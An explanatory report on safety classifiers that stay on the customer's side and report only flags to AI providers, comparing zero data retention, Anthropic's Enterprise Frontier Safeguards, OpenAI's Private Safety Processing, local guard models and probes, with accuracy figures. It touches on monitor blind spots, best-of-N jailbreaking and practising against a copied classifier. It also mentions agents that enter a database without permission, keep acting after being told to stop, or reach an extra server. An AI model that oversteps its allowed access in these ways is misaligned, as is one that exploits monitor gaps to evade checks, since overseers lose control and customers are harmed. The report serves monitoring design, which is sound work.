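# Customer-side safety classifiers that report only flags to the AI provider

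## The monitoring problem and the terms it needs

A customer-side safety classifier is a program that checks the use of an AI model for signs of harm. It runs where the customer, the organisation using the model, keeps its data. When it detects a possible problem, it sends the provider, the company that built the model, only a notice called a flag, without the text that triggered it. This appeals to customers such as banks, law firms and government laboratories, which are often not allowed to let outsiders read what their staff type into a model. The provider still wants to know whether someone is using the model to do damage.

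Suppose a bank runs a capable language model on servers in its own data centre. The prompts contain account details, unannounced deals and descriptions of the bank's network, and the bank's rules forbid any of this to leave its systems. Somebody with a valid login then starts using the model to plan a break-in at another company. The firm that built the model would want to know, but the requests never reach its servers.

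The bank is imaginary, but such set-ups exist. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its supercomputer Venado, which is on a classified network. The announcement does not cover whether or how OpenAI monitors the model's use there.

The *provider* is the company that built the model. The *customer* is the organisation that deploys it, here the bank, and the bank's staff, agents and clients are the *users*. *Content* covers prompts, outputs, files and tool calls (the commands a model issues to other software). *On-premise deployment* means that the model runs on hardware the customer controls, so requests never reach the provider. General usage is a little looser. TechTarget's *When to run AI on-premises vs. in the cloud* covers any hardware a business owns, leases or directly controls, including private clouds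 and rented space in shared data centres. For monitoring, who owns the hardware matters less than whether requests pass through the provider's systems.

### How providers normally monitor

When a model runs in a cloud, monitoring starts with a *safety classifier*, a program that scores content for signs of harm and is usually a machine-learning model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, the company's language model, some with a special prompt and others with extra training. Several run at once, each detecting one type of harm.

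The provider also keeps the content for a while. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. Anthropic sets the same period for its most capable models in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, reasoning that some attacks, such as espionage and extortion campaigns, become visible only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives a smaller example, in which a handful of requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

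With the logs, the provider can look for patterns and then check them. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores a customer's traffic by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional (for example, repeated attempts to get round the safeguards). Another AI model may then review the suspicious material. If that model's confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read the prompts and outputs and confirm or correct the classification. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse and, except in severe or recurring cases, usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem.

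How much of this the provider can still do when the content stays with the customer depends on where the model runs. Under *zero data retention*, a contract by which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after processing them (with stated exceptions, such as images that may show child sexual abuse), the model may still run in the provider's cloud, where a classifier can score each request as it comes in. But the provider has no log, so it cannot compare requests from different days, and no human reviews the content. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies.

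In a true on-premise deployment, the provider also loses the classifier, because no request passes through its systems. It would have to install a classifier on the customer's machines and rely on whatever data those machines send back.

The missing log is probably easier to replace than human review. The customer can store the content on its own systems and run a classifier over it there. The customer's own staff can also review the content, and many regulated firms insist on this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as things that only certain people may see. But if the customer's staff do the review, the provider has to take the customer's word for what they found.

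### One request, from prompt to report

Suppose Tuesday's request comes with a scan of twelve servers and asks the model to find the ones with known security holes and write a script that breaks into them. The content is the request, the scan, the script the model writes and any commands it runs itself.

The classifier gives all this a score between 0 and 1 for the category "cyberattack". The *threshold* is the score above which the classifier raises a flag, and somebody has to choose it. If the threshold is 0.80 and this request scores 0.87, the classifier flags it. The *flag* is only the verdict that the score is above the threshold. Not every classifier uses a fine-grained score. The filter models that Microsoft describes sort content into four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity. A cyberattack fits none of these categories, so the bank would need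 a classifier with other categories before it could choose a threshold.

An *alert* is a report of one flag, or of one pattern across several requests, with fields such as category, severity and time, but no content. For the bank, it might read "cyberattack, high severity, Tuesday, 14:05." OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) outlines a design in which the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity, unless the customer chooses to share more. A *count* is the number of flags in a period, such as a month, without the individual alerts.

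The provider cannot tell from the alert alone what happened at 14:05. A thief may have been planning a break-in, or the bank's penetration tester, who is paid to attack its systems before criminals do, may have been working on twelve servers the bank owns. Both could have sent the same request, word for word, and triggered the same alert. A person who had the content and knew something about the bank could quickly tell the two apart, because the tester has a work order and the addresses belong to the bank.

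If the tester sent the request, the flag is a false positive. If the thief sent it, it is a true positive. The two rates that describe a classifier's accuracy build on this distinction, and they are easy to misread. The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, which is not the same as the share of flags that are false. The *flag rate* is what an outsider can observe: flags divided by requests (or sessions) in the same period. If a fraction *p* of all requests is harmful, then

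flag rate = (true positive rate × *p*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

In a made-up example, the bank's users send 1,000,000 requests in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The month's count is about 1,090, the flag rate is about 0.11%, and roughly eleven flags in twelve are false. Without any harmful requests, the count would have been about 1,000, so the provider would have to detect an attacker from the difference between 1,000 and 1,090.

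Changing the threshold trades one error for the other, since raising it flags fewer testers but misses more thieves. Flags per request is also a poor way to compare a classifier that scores each request separately with one that looks for patterns across requests, because the second may raise a single flag for forty requests.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally uses the model to cause. *Misbehaviour* comes from the AI itself, when an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with access to other software) goes beyond what its users told it to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to enter an internal database its users never meant it to access. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after someone has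 told it to stop.

Whether an incident counts as misuse depends on what people directed the agent to do, not on how much the agent did by itself. Help Net Security also describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This was misuse because people had directed the agents at their targets. But if the bank's penetration tester asks an agent to examine twelve servers and it goes on to a thirteenth, the tester has done nothing wrong.

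The difference between misuse and misbehaviour affects what input a classifier needs. A request for help with a break-in can look suspicious from its wording alone. An agent's connection to the thirteenth server looks like any other unless the classifier also has the original instruction, so detecting misbehaviour requires both the instructions and the tool calls. The difference also affects who wants the alert. A customer whose agent has strayed is usually the first victim and has every reason to want to know, but an alert about misuse may go to the person responsible for the misuse.

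### Blocking and reporting

A classifier can trigger two different responses. *Blocking* stops the answer before it reaches the user. *Reporting* leaves the answer alone and informs someone, usually later. (There are half-measures: when a classifier suspects spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer the reply.)

A classifier that blocks has to return a result while the user waits, using only the conversation so far, and each false positive denies a user an answer. A classifier that only reports can be slower and larger and can analyze a week of past traffic, but the user already has the model's output by the time it raises a flag. Anthropic has used real-time classifiers to block uses of concern and more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safeguards.

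A provider that can install a blocking classifier on the customer's machines still needs reports, mainly because attackers try again. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A blocker that reports nothing may refuse 300 of them and let the 301st through without anyone learning that there was an attacker. Reports also make it possible to act against a person or an account rather than a single prompt. In a cloud, the provider can issue a warning or close the account itself, but on-premise it has to ask the customer to act or fall back on the contract.

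### Three adversaries

Several kinds of attacker could be behind the request on Tuesday. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which surveys the most notable operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and commercial spyware vendors. For flag-only reporting, the attacker's relationship to the customer matters more than the motive, and there are three possible relationships.

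The attacker may be *an outsider with stolen credentials*. IT Masters Mag's *Hackers usan AI Claude para ciberataques* reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a cybercrime group, stole API keys for AI services (an API key works much like a password for software) and used them to scout or break into other organisations. A stolen key for a cloud model may work from anywhere, but if the model runs on the bank's own servers, the thief first has to get into the bank's network. This makes the attack harder, but it also means that a thief who is using the model is already inside the network. The bank is also a victim of such an attack, so both it and the provider want to stop it.

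*An insider at the customer*, such as an employee or contractor, has a valid login and knows what normal work looks like. Banks have long monitored their staff for insider risk and would mostly welcome another source of warnings, though they may be less keen for the provider to receive those warnings too. An insider who administers the logs or the classifier could interfere with both.

*The customer itself* may be misusing the model. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports one such accusation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, through more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. It alleged that the purpose was to improve Alibaba's own models with Claude's answers. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Those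 were cloud accounts whose traffic Anthropic could observe. An on-premise customer with similar aims would hold the content, run the classifier and send the reports, so it could leave some reports out unless special hardware made that difficult. Such hardware combines an *enclave*, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its memory, with *attestation*, a signed statement of which software is running in the enclave.

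No working system yet tests all of this. The two closest, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, both date from 2026 and can leave stored content with the customer, but the model itself still runs in a cloud. Experience with them therefore applies only partly to the bank's data centre, and several questions remain open. Would the bank agree to any of this monitoring? Who should run the classifier, and who should hold the logs? How much can a classifier catch if it sees only one organisation's traffic? What does an alert alone, sent at 14:05 on a Tuesday, reveal about the bank? How would the provider know that the bank had passed on every flag, and could someone with a copy of the classifier practise against it until it stopped raising any? Who decides the penetration tester's case when the provider cannot read the request? If the monthly count rises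 from 1,090 to 2,000, have attacks increased, or has somebody changed the threshold?

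## Who runs the classifier and who holds the content

The bank that runs a model in its own data centre is an extreme case. Most organisations that want to keep content from the provider still use a cloud-hosted model. Their options differ in where the model runs, where the classifier runs, who stores the content, who updates the classifier, and what is sent to the provider. These can vary separately. For example, a customer may hold every stored prompt while the provider runs the classifier, or the customer may run the classifier while another company decides which categories it detects.

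### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider runs both the model and the classifier but does not keep the content. Anthropic now calls its version "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from a newer product. Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer, but it keeps the results of its User Safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If the bank's penetration tester sent Tuesday's request to Claude in the cloud, Anthropic's classifier would process the full text, and Anthropic would keep the result but not the text.

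Zero data retention has a large exception. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when the company's automated systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. Legacy ZDR is not flag-only reporting, because the provider may keep the content that triggered the flag. In the made-up month above, the classifier raised about 1,090 flags, of which about 1,000 were false. If Anthropic's classifier performed the same way and the company kept everything it was allowed to, it would hold about 1,000 harmless requests from the bank, which could easily include the tester's scan of twelve servers.

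Other companies use the phrase "zero data retention" for different terms. OpenAI names one exception, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law obliges it to report. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells other companies' models through its Bedrock service and by default keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models for up to 30 days for automated analysis, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention. The French developer Mistral appears to go further. Under the terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, Mistral's permission to process personal data for abuse monitoring on its APIs does not apply where zero data retention is active. A customer comparing two offers of "zero data retention" has to ask what happens to flagged content and whether the classifier runs at all.

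Anthropic does not normally offer Legacy ZDR on its strongest models, which it designates as "Covered Models" because their capabilities create a higher risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. These models require 30 days of retention, and a request to Fable 5 from an organisation that has not enabled retention returns an error. An organisation can enable it for one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep Legacy ZDR in the others. Some eligible customers may also use the Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time, for internal applications, while they wait for the newer product.

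### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, from request to report

That newer product is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. EFS still stores prompts and responses for 30 days, but in the customer's own cloud account. The model still runs in the cloud, so the bank could use EFS only if it were willing to send its requests there.

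The bank first supplies a storage location in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. It sets the access policies, turns on audit logging and provides its own encryption key. When Anthropic announced the design in September, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were three separate options, so two EFS customers may not have the same protections. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the bank pays its cloud provider for storage, reads, writes and key operations. With Covered Models, using a customer-managed key disables structured outputs, which force the model's replies into a fixed format.

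On Tuesday, the tester sends the request through the Messages API, the standard programming interface to Claude. The model processes it in full, but the real-time classifiers can still block the answer. The service then writes an encrypted record, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, to the bank's storage and deletes its temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that these records can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. It also reports that the customer's staff cannot read them directly, although the customer owns the storage and controls the key.

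Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described to Bloomberg's Rachel Metz how the stored data is scanned. Her article, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic software run by the cloud service does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the data. That could mean a scan every 15 minutes or a scan that takes 15 minutes, and the difference considerably affects how soon anyone would learn of a stolen login. According to Anthropic, the software searches recent traffic for signs of a stolen login and for serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can therefore compare a request with those from the previous week.

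If the software detects a problem, it creates a *Safety Case*, Anthropic's product name for an alert. (In AI safety, the term usually means an argument that a system is safe.) A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. Its fields include harm categories, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). For the bank, it might contain the category "cyberattack", the status "open" and three transcript IDs. The bank's security team can collect it from storage or through an API and add it to the software that already gathers alerts from the bank's other systems. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own developer service, the team then has seven calendar days to review the transcripts and respond.

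Neither Exame nor Abdullahi explains how the team reviews transcripts that it cannot read. The team may use the IDs to find the same conversations in the bank's own application logs, or a tool may open individual records on request. If the team relies on the bank's logs, a customer that keeps no logs of its own would receive an alert with no text to check it against.

**What Anthropic receives.** In September, Anthropic wrote that flags would go directly to the customer and that no review by its employees was necessary. It did not mention receiving anything itself. In November, Turow said that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot access the related data. Abdullahi likewise reports that Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata". Turow's account is more reliable than the September one because it comes from the person responsible and describes the product as released. Neither Metz nor Abdullahi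 lists the fields in Anthropic's copy, so it is unclear whether Anthropic gets the whole Safety Case, including transcript IDs, or something shorter.

The human review that EFS removes was already narrow. Under the standard 30-day retention, Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers read flagged content and records each access in a log they cannot alter. Help Net Security reports that with EFS, only automated monitoring systems on the provider's side can access the conversations, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review them.

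EFS applies to requests made through the Messages API in a workspace set up for it. It does not cover uploaded files, batch job results, the containers where Claude runs code, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the customer's agents. It also excludes workspaces in the mode for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service refuses new jobs and its Managed Agents service does not run sessions, so no data leaves the arrangement through either service. Code execution is riskier for the customer. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block an ineligible feature, and it may keep data from code-execution containers for up to 30 days. If the tester has Claude run the break-in script in one of these containers instead of on the bank's machines, Anthropic could end up storing some of the content.

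The two-year exception for flagged content raises a similar doubt. Anthropic lists it under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", and EFS is one of the arrangements the document covers. Read literally, the exception lets Anthropic keep a request that a real-time classifier flags on its way to the model. That is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance that it retains no copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. The wording may predate EFS and not have been updated, but a bank's lawyers would want the contract to state which rule applies.

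### When a cloud company operates the safeguards

Who operates EFS depends on how the customer buys Claude. If the bank uses the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS or the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud, Anthropic processes the data. If it uses Bedrock or the Google-managed version, the cloud company processes the data. The cloud company then also operates the safeguards, and the entire data flow stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security. Turow's statement that Anthropic receives an alert suggests that "entire" covers the content but not the alert. Support for Microsoft Foundry, another cloud route, is still to come.

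The cloud companies were enforcing rules on Anthropic's behalf before EFS. In June 2026, AWS required Bedrock customers to opt in to data sharing before they could call Fable 5. Under its later terms, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection, and AWS does any human review of flagged traffic. Bedrock customers choose their retention setting separately for each AWS region. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a region the customer has not configured uses each model's default. A bank that changed the setting in one region and then ran requests in another could therefore be wrong about what AWS was storing. Google Cloud uses its own abuse monitoring systems to enforce Anthropic's terms.

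Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes Google's classifier for child sexual abuse images from the trust and safety filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". Anthropic already supplies filters along with a model that another company hosts, so in principle it could ship the same package to a bank to run on-premise. The bank would have different incentives, however, because the filters would monitor its own use, whereas Google hosts the model for thousands of other organisations and has its own reasons to stop abuse by any of them.

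### Private Safety Processing and Private Inference

Like EFS, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to find patterns across related interactions. In its August 2026 preview, OpenAI described two ways to store the content. In a zero-retention deployment, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Alternatively, OpenAI stores it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and that OpenAI's staff have no copy of.

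With either option, OpenAI would receive only the category and severity of Tuesday's alert, perhaps "cyberattack, high". The signal presumably also identifies the account, because OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to take enforcement action. The customer can investigate using the information in its own systems, and can send OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about what the provider receives, but less clear about how the analysis works. Software must read prompts to compare them, so it needs some way to use the customer's keys even if OpenAI's employees have none. The August preview does not explain how the software gets access to the keys or whose machines it runs on. Particularly when OpenAI stores the content, the protection depends on a separation between OpenAI's employees and its software.

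The rollout has been slow. In late November, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* that the rollout had begun in September, that only a small group of companies had access, and that OpenAI had given no date for a wider launch.

The same article describes Private Inference, the second part of OpenAI's Private Intelligence package. It has been in a closed alpha test since November 2026. Private Safety Processing limits what OpenAI's staff can learn from content after the model has answered, while Private Inference would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even during processing. It uses confidential computing, running the model inside an enclave with verifiable access controls. iXBT compares it to how Apple handles Siri requests in the cloud.

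Private Inference would bring OpenAI much closer to the position a provider has in an on-premise deployment. If OpenAI cannot see a prompt during processing, its ordinary classifiers cannot score it either. They would have to run inside the protected environment and send out only their verdicts, so OpenAI would depend on flags from a place it could not see into, much as it would with the bank's data centre. But it would still own the hardware and choose the software, which it could not count on at the bank.

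### Classifiers on the customer's own hardware

Some classifiers run entirely on the customer's side, but not necessarily for the provider's purposes. AI Guard, a product from the privacy and compliance software company OneTrust, inspects text on its way to and from a model. OneTrust's *FAQ* describes it as a container, a self-contained software package, that runs on the customer's premises. The customer's application sends each piece of text to the container, which checks it for sensitive data. The application can then mask the sensitive data or block the whole text, depending on the customer's policy. The model may run elsewhere, for example on Bedrock or in Microsoft's cloud.

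AI Guard sends aggregated metrics to OneTrust's cloud, every hour by default. These cover the number of matches for each classifier, the number of maskings and blocks, the model's response times and the number of user sessions. Prompts and responses stay with the customer. OneTrust could calculate a rough flag rate from the match and session counts, although one session can produce many matches.

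AI Guard would help little with Tuesday's request. Its more than 300 classifiers look for information such as personal data, credentials, financial data and health information. They might match a password in the tester's scan, but they are meant to stop the bank's secrets from leaking, not to detect a planned break-in. The metrics also go to OneTrust rather than the company that built the model. OneTrust does not yet recommend the product for the large volumes typical of public-facing applications.

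AI Guard shows that local classification with hourly counts is ordinary engineering. It also has a practical way to handle updates. OneTrust defines the classification profiles, customers manage them in its online console, and the local service periodically refreshes its stored copy. Customers cannot yet write their own profiles, but they can select individual classifiers. The minimum confidence for a match is a setting on the AI Guard server, which the customer hosts. OneTrust therefore does not fully control the threshold, and a change in the hourly count may come from a change in that setting.

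A more direct way to detect misuse on-premise is to run a *guard model*, a language model trained to judge whether content breaks a safety policy. OpenAI has published the weights of one family, gpt-oss-safeguard, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these models without contacting OpenAI. The bank could run one alongside its main model, write a policy on cyberattacks and send the flags to its own security team. The provider would receive nothing unless the bank added a reporting channel.

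At a disconnected site, such as the classified network at Los Alamos, even that channel is missing. Updates have to enter, and reports have to leave, on physical media or through a controlled transfer. Suppose the site exports a count once a month and imports a new classifier once a quarter. The provider might learn of an attack 30 days after it happened, and a new jailbreak might work for three months before the classifier could recognise it. An inspector would probably have to approve each export. A single number is easier to approve than a list of alerts with times and categories, so disconnected sites may never be able to offer more than counts.

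Several companies sell proprietary models for hardware that the customer controls. Google offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in a customer's data centre, and Cohere and Mistral offer private deployments. It is unclear from their cloud terms whether any of them asks for safety flags from these installations. Mistral's exception for zero data retention, for example, concerns its APIs and not a model that a bank runs itself. An outbound connection doesn't prove that a product reports misuse either. AI Guard contacts OneTrust to validate access tokens as well as to send metrics, and a model server could check its licence every day without reporting a flag.

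### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Where the classifier runs | Who stores content | Who updates the classifier | What leaves for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Legacy ZDR | Cloud | With the model, on each request | Nobody by default; Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years | Anthropic | Classifier results, possibly flagged content |
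| EFS, Anthropic-managed | Cloud | In the cloud, on data in the customer's storage | Customer, in sealed form under its own key | Anthropic | An alert or metadata; full list of fields not public |
| EFS on Bedrock or Google-managed | Amazon's or Google's cloud | In the same cloud; the cloud company operates it | Customer, in the same cloud | Anthropic supplies the software | An alert, by Turow's account |
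| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's cloud | Not specified in the August preview | Customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Presumably OpenAI | Category and severity |
| OneTrust AI Guard | Anywhere | Customer's hardware | Customer, if anyone | OneTrust defines the profiles; customer selects them | Nothing; OneTrust gets hourly metrics |
| Guard model at a disconnected site | Customer's hardware | Customer's hardware | Customer | Customer, by importing a new version | Nothing, unless someone exports a report |

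### Is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "customer-side"?

EFS does not clearly fit the definition of a customer-side classifier, because the customer holds the stored content in its own account and under its own key, but the provider supplies the software that reads it. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, described the split in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

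There is a reasonable case for calling EFS customer-side. The customer decides who can access the storage, can log each access, and can withdraw the key, after which the scans should fail. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and Anthropic is supposed to receive only an alert. If the purpose is to stop outsiders from reading or archiving client data, EFS achieves much of what a classifier in the bank's own data centre would.

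But the key gives the bank little control over what the scanner sends out. The scanner can only work on decrypted text, so the bank has to give it standing permission to decrypt. After that, Anthropic's software and promises, not the encryption, limit what the scanner sends. If a later version added a short summary of each conversation to the alert, the bank's key would not stop it. The bank could withdraw the key in protest, but since Anthropic makes retention a condition for using Covered Models, it would probably lose access to the models too. With AI Guard, by contrast, the bank can inspect the hourly message on its own network and block it.

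Live requests also make the label "customer-side" questionable, because every prompt passes through the cloud service before a sealed copy reaches the bank's storage. EFS restricts what the provider keeps and who can read it afterwards, but the prompt still enters the provider's systems or, on Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud company's.

In EFS, the customer holds the stored content and the provider runs the detection, except on Bedrock and the Google-managed version, where the cloud company runs it with the provider's software. The alerts are flag-only in the sense that matters for confidentiality, since they contain no prompts or responses. But the classifier is not customer-side, because it does not run on the customer's machines.

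Lessons from EFS about alert fields, the seven-day response and detection across many requests should carry over fairly well to on-premise monitoring, because these would work in much the same way in the bank's data centre, but lessons about complete records may not. In EFS, the cloud service that answers the request also writes the sealed record, so a customer would find it hard to leave out a conversation. In the bank's data centre, the bank's own servers would write the log, and the classifier could scan only what the bank had chosen to record.

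## What a classifier in the customer's environment can detect

Even with a complete log, a local classifier will miss some harm. How much depends on what kind of program it is and how many requests it analyzes together.

### Three kinds of classifier

A small guard model is the easiest classifier to install. It reads a prompt, a response or both and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The open guard models listed in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers), so most would fit on one data-centre graphics card. The host only has to pass the text along, so a guard model works with any main model. However, guard models are often limited to a fixed list of harms. None of Meta's five Llama Guard models on the list accepts user-defined categories, although NemotronGuard and YuFeng-XGuard do.

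The bank could instead give a larger, general-purpose model a written policy and ask whether each request breaks it. The policy might allow testing of the bank's own servers and forbid anything aimed at another company, and the bank could change it by editing a paragraph, without training a model. The input is again text, but the host needs more memory and takes longer. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, measured 0.72 seconds per prompt for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.19 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter guard model Qwen3Guard. The difference hardly matters for a classifier that only reports, since even the slower model could process a million short prompts one by one in about 200 hours, well within the month. There are also smaller models trained to detect policy violations, such as PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-8B, which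 *UniGuard* (2026) uses for comparison.

A *probe* doesn't read text at all. While the main model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe takes very little extra compute, because the main model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with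 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

In exchange, the host has to give the probe access to the main model's activations. With a proprietary model, the bank would not have that access, so the provider would probably have to build the probe into the software it ships. Early accuracy results are good. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, and in a preliminary comparison in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) they beat much larger ones. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for detecting cyber-misuse of Google's models, found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. A bank whose staff paste in entire contracts and server logs would soon have this problem.

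### Measured accuracy

Anthropic has published detailed tests of the classifiers it runs around its own models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, listed permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained one classifier on prompts and another on outputs. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field.

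The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the prototype, so that result and the 0.38-point increase should not be quoted as if one classifier had achieved both.

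The 2026 successor uses a probe to score every exchange and pass the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and response together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05%. The system needed 3.5% of the extra computation that the previous generation had needed. Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

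The newer design is clearly cheaper to run, but its gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on a single high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and a simple random model gives about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. At the rate of an intermediate design without the probe, the average would be 1.7, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 50%.

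A provider could ship classifiers like these to a bank, but outside organisations cannot get them as separate products today, so Waibl and colleagues left them out of their comparison. Anthropic tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not break-ins.

The comparison covers 33 other systems from 17 developers. For requests in plain language, the test set had 100 prompts in each of 11 harm categories, including cyberattacks, plus 300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, which a bank could run itself, flagged 94.9% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which a bank could also run, flagged 93.5% of the harmful prompts and 0.3% of the harmless ones. The difference in detection was not statistically significant.

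The bank should expect worse results than these, for two reasons. The test set contains only clear-cut cases, so it would not include a request like the penetration tester's. And although the classifier flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 false flags in the bank's month of a million requests.

Disguised requests were harder to classify. Waibl and colleagues also wrapped harmless questions in the strange formats that jailbreaks use. The median false positive rate on these was 50.4% for specialised jailbreak detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. The specialised detectors seem to react to the odd format rather than the intent. Using a newer or larger general-purpose model mostly reduced false positives and rarely caught more attacks.

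Results for the same classifier also vary a lot between tests. Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment*, a design decision record for sites without internet access, reports that Llama Guard 3 8B missed 38% of harmful items and flagged 0.2% of harmless ones. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, the same model missed a similar 34.5% of harmful items but flagged 4.8% of harmless ones. Differences in the test items presumably explain most of the gap in false positives.

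| Classifier | Test | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Microsoft | 81% | 0.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Microsoft | 62% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | *Safety-Flag* | 65.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | *Safety-Flag* | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | *Safety-Flag* | 89.1% | 13.1% |
| General-purpose models, average | *Safety-Flag* | 81.8% | 32.9% |
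| Qwen3Guard 8B | Waibl and colleagues | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Waibl and colleagues | 93.5% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's record is the closest of these to the bank's situation, because the classifier had to run on limited hardware without an outside service. Microsoft chose the 1-billion-parameter model over the 8-billion one. The smaller model missed 19% of the harm, half as much as the larger one, took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.07, and was easier to set up. Microsoft accepted the smaller model's higher false positive rate as reasonable.

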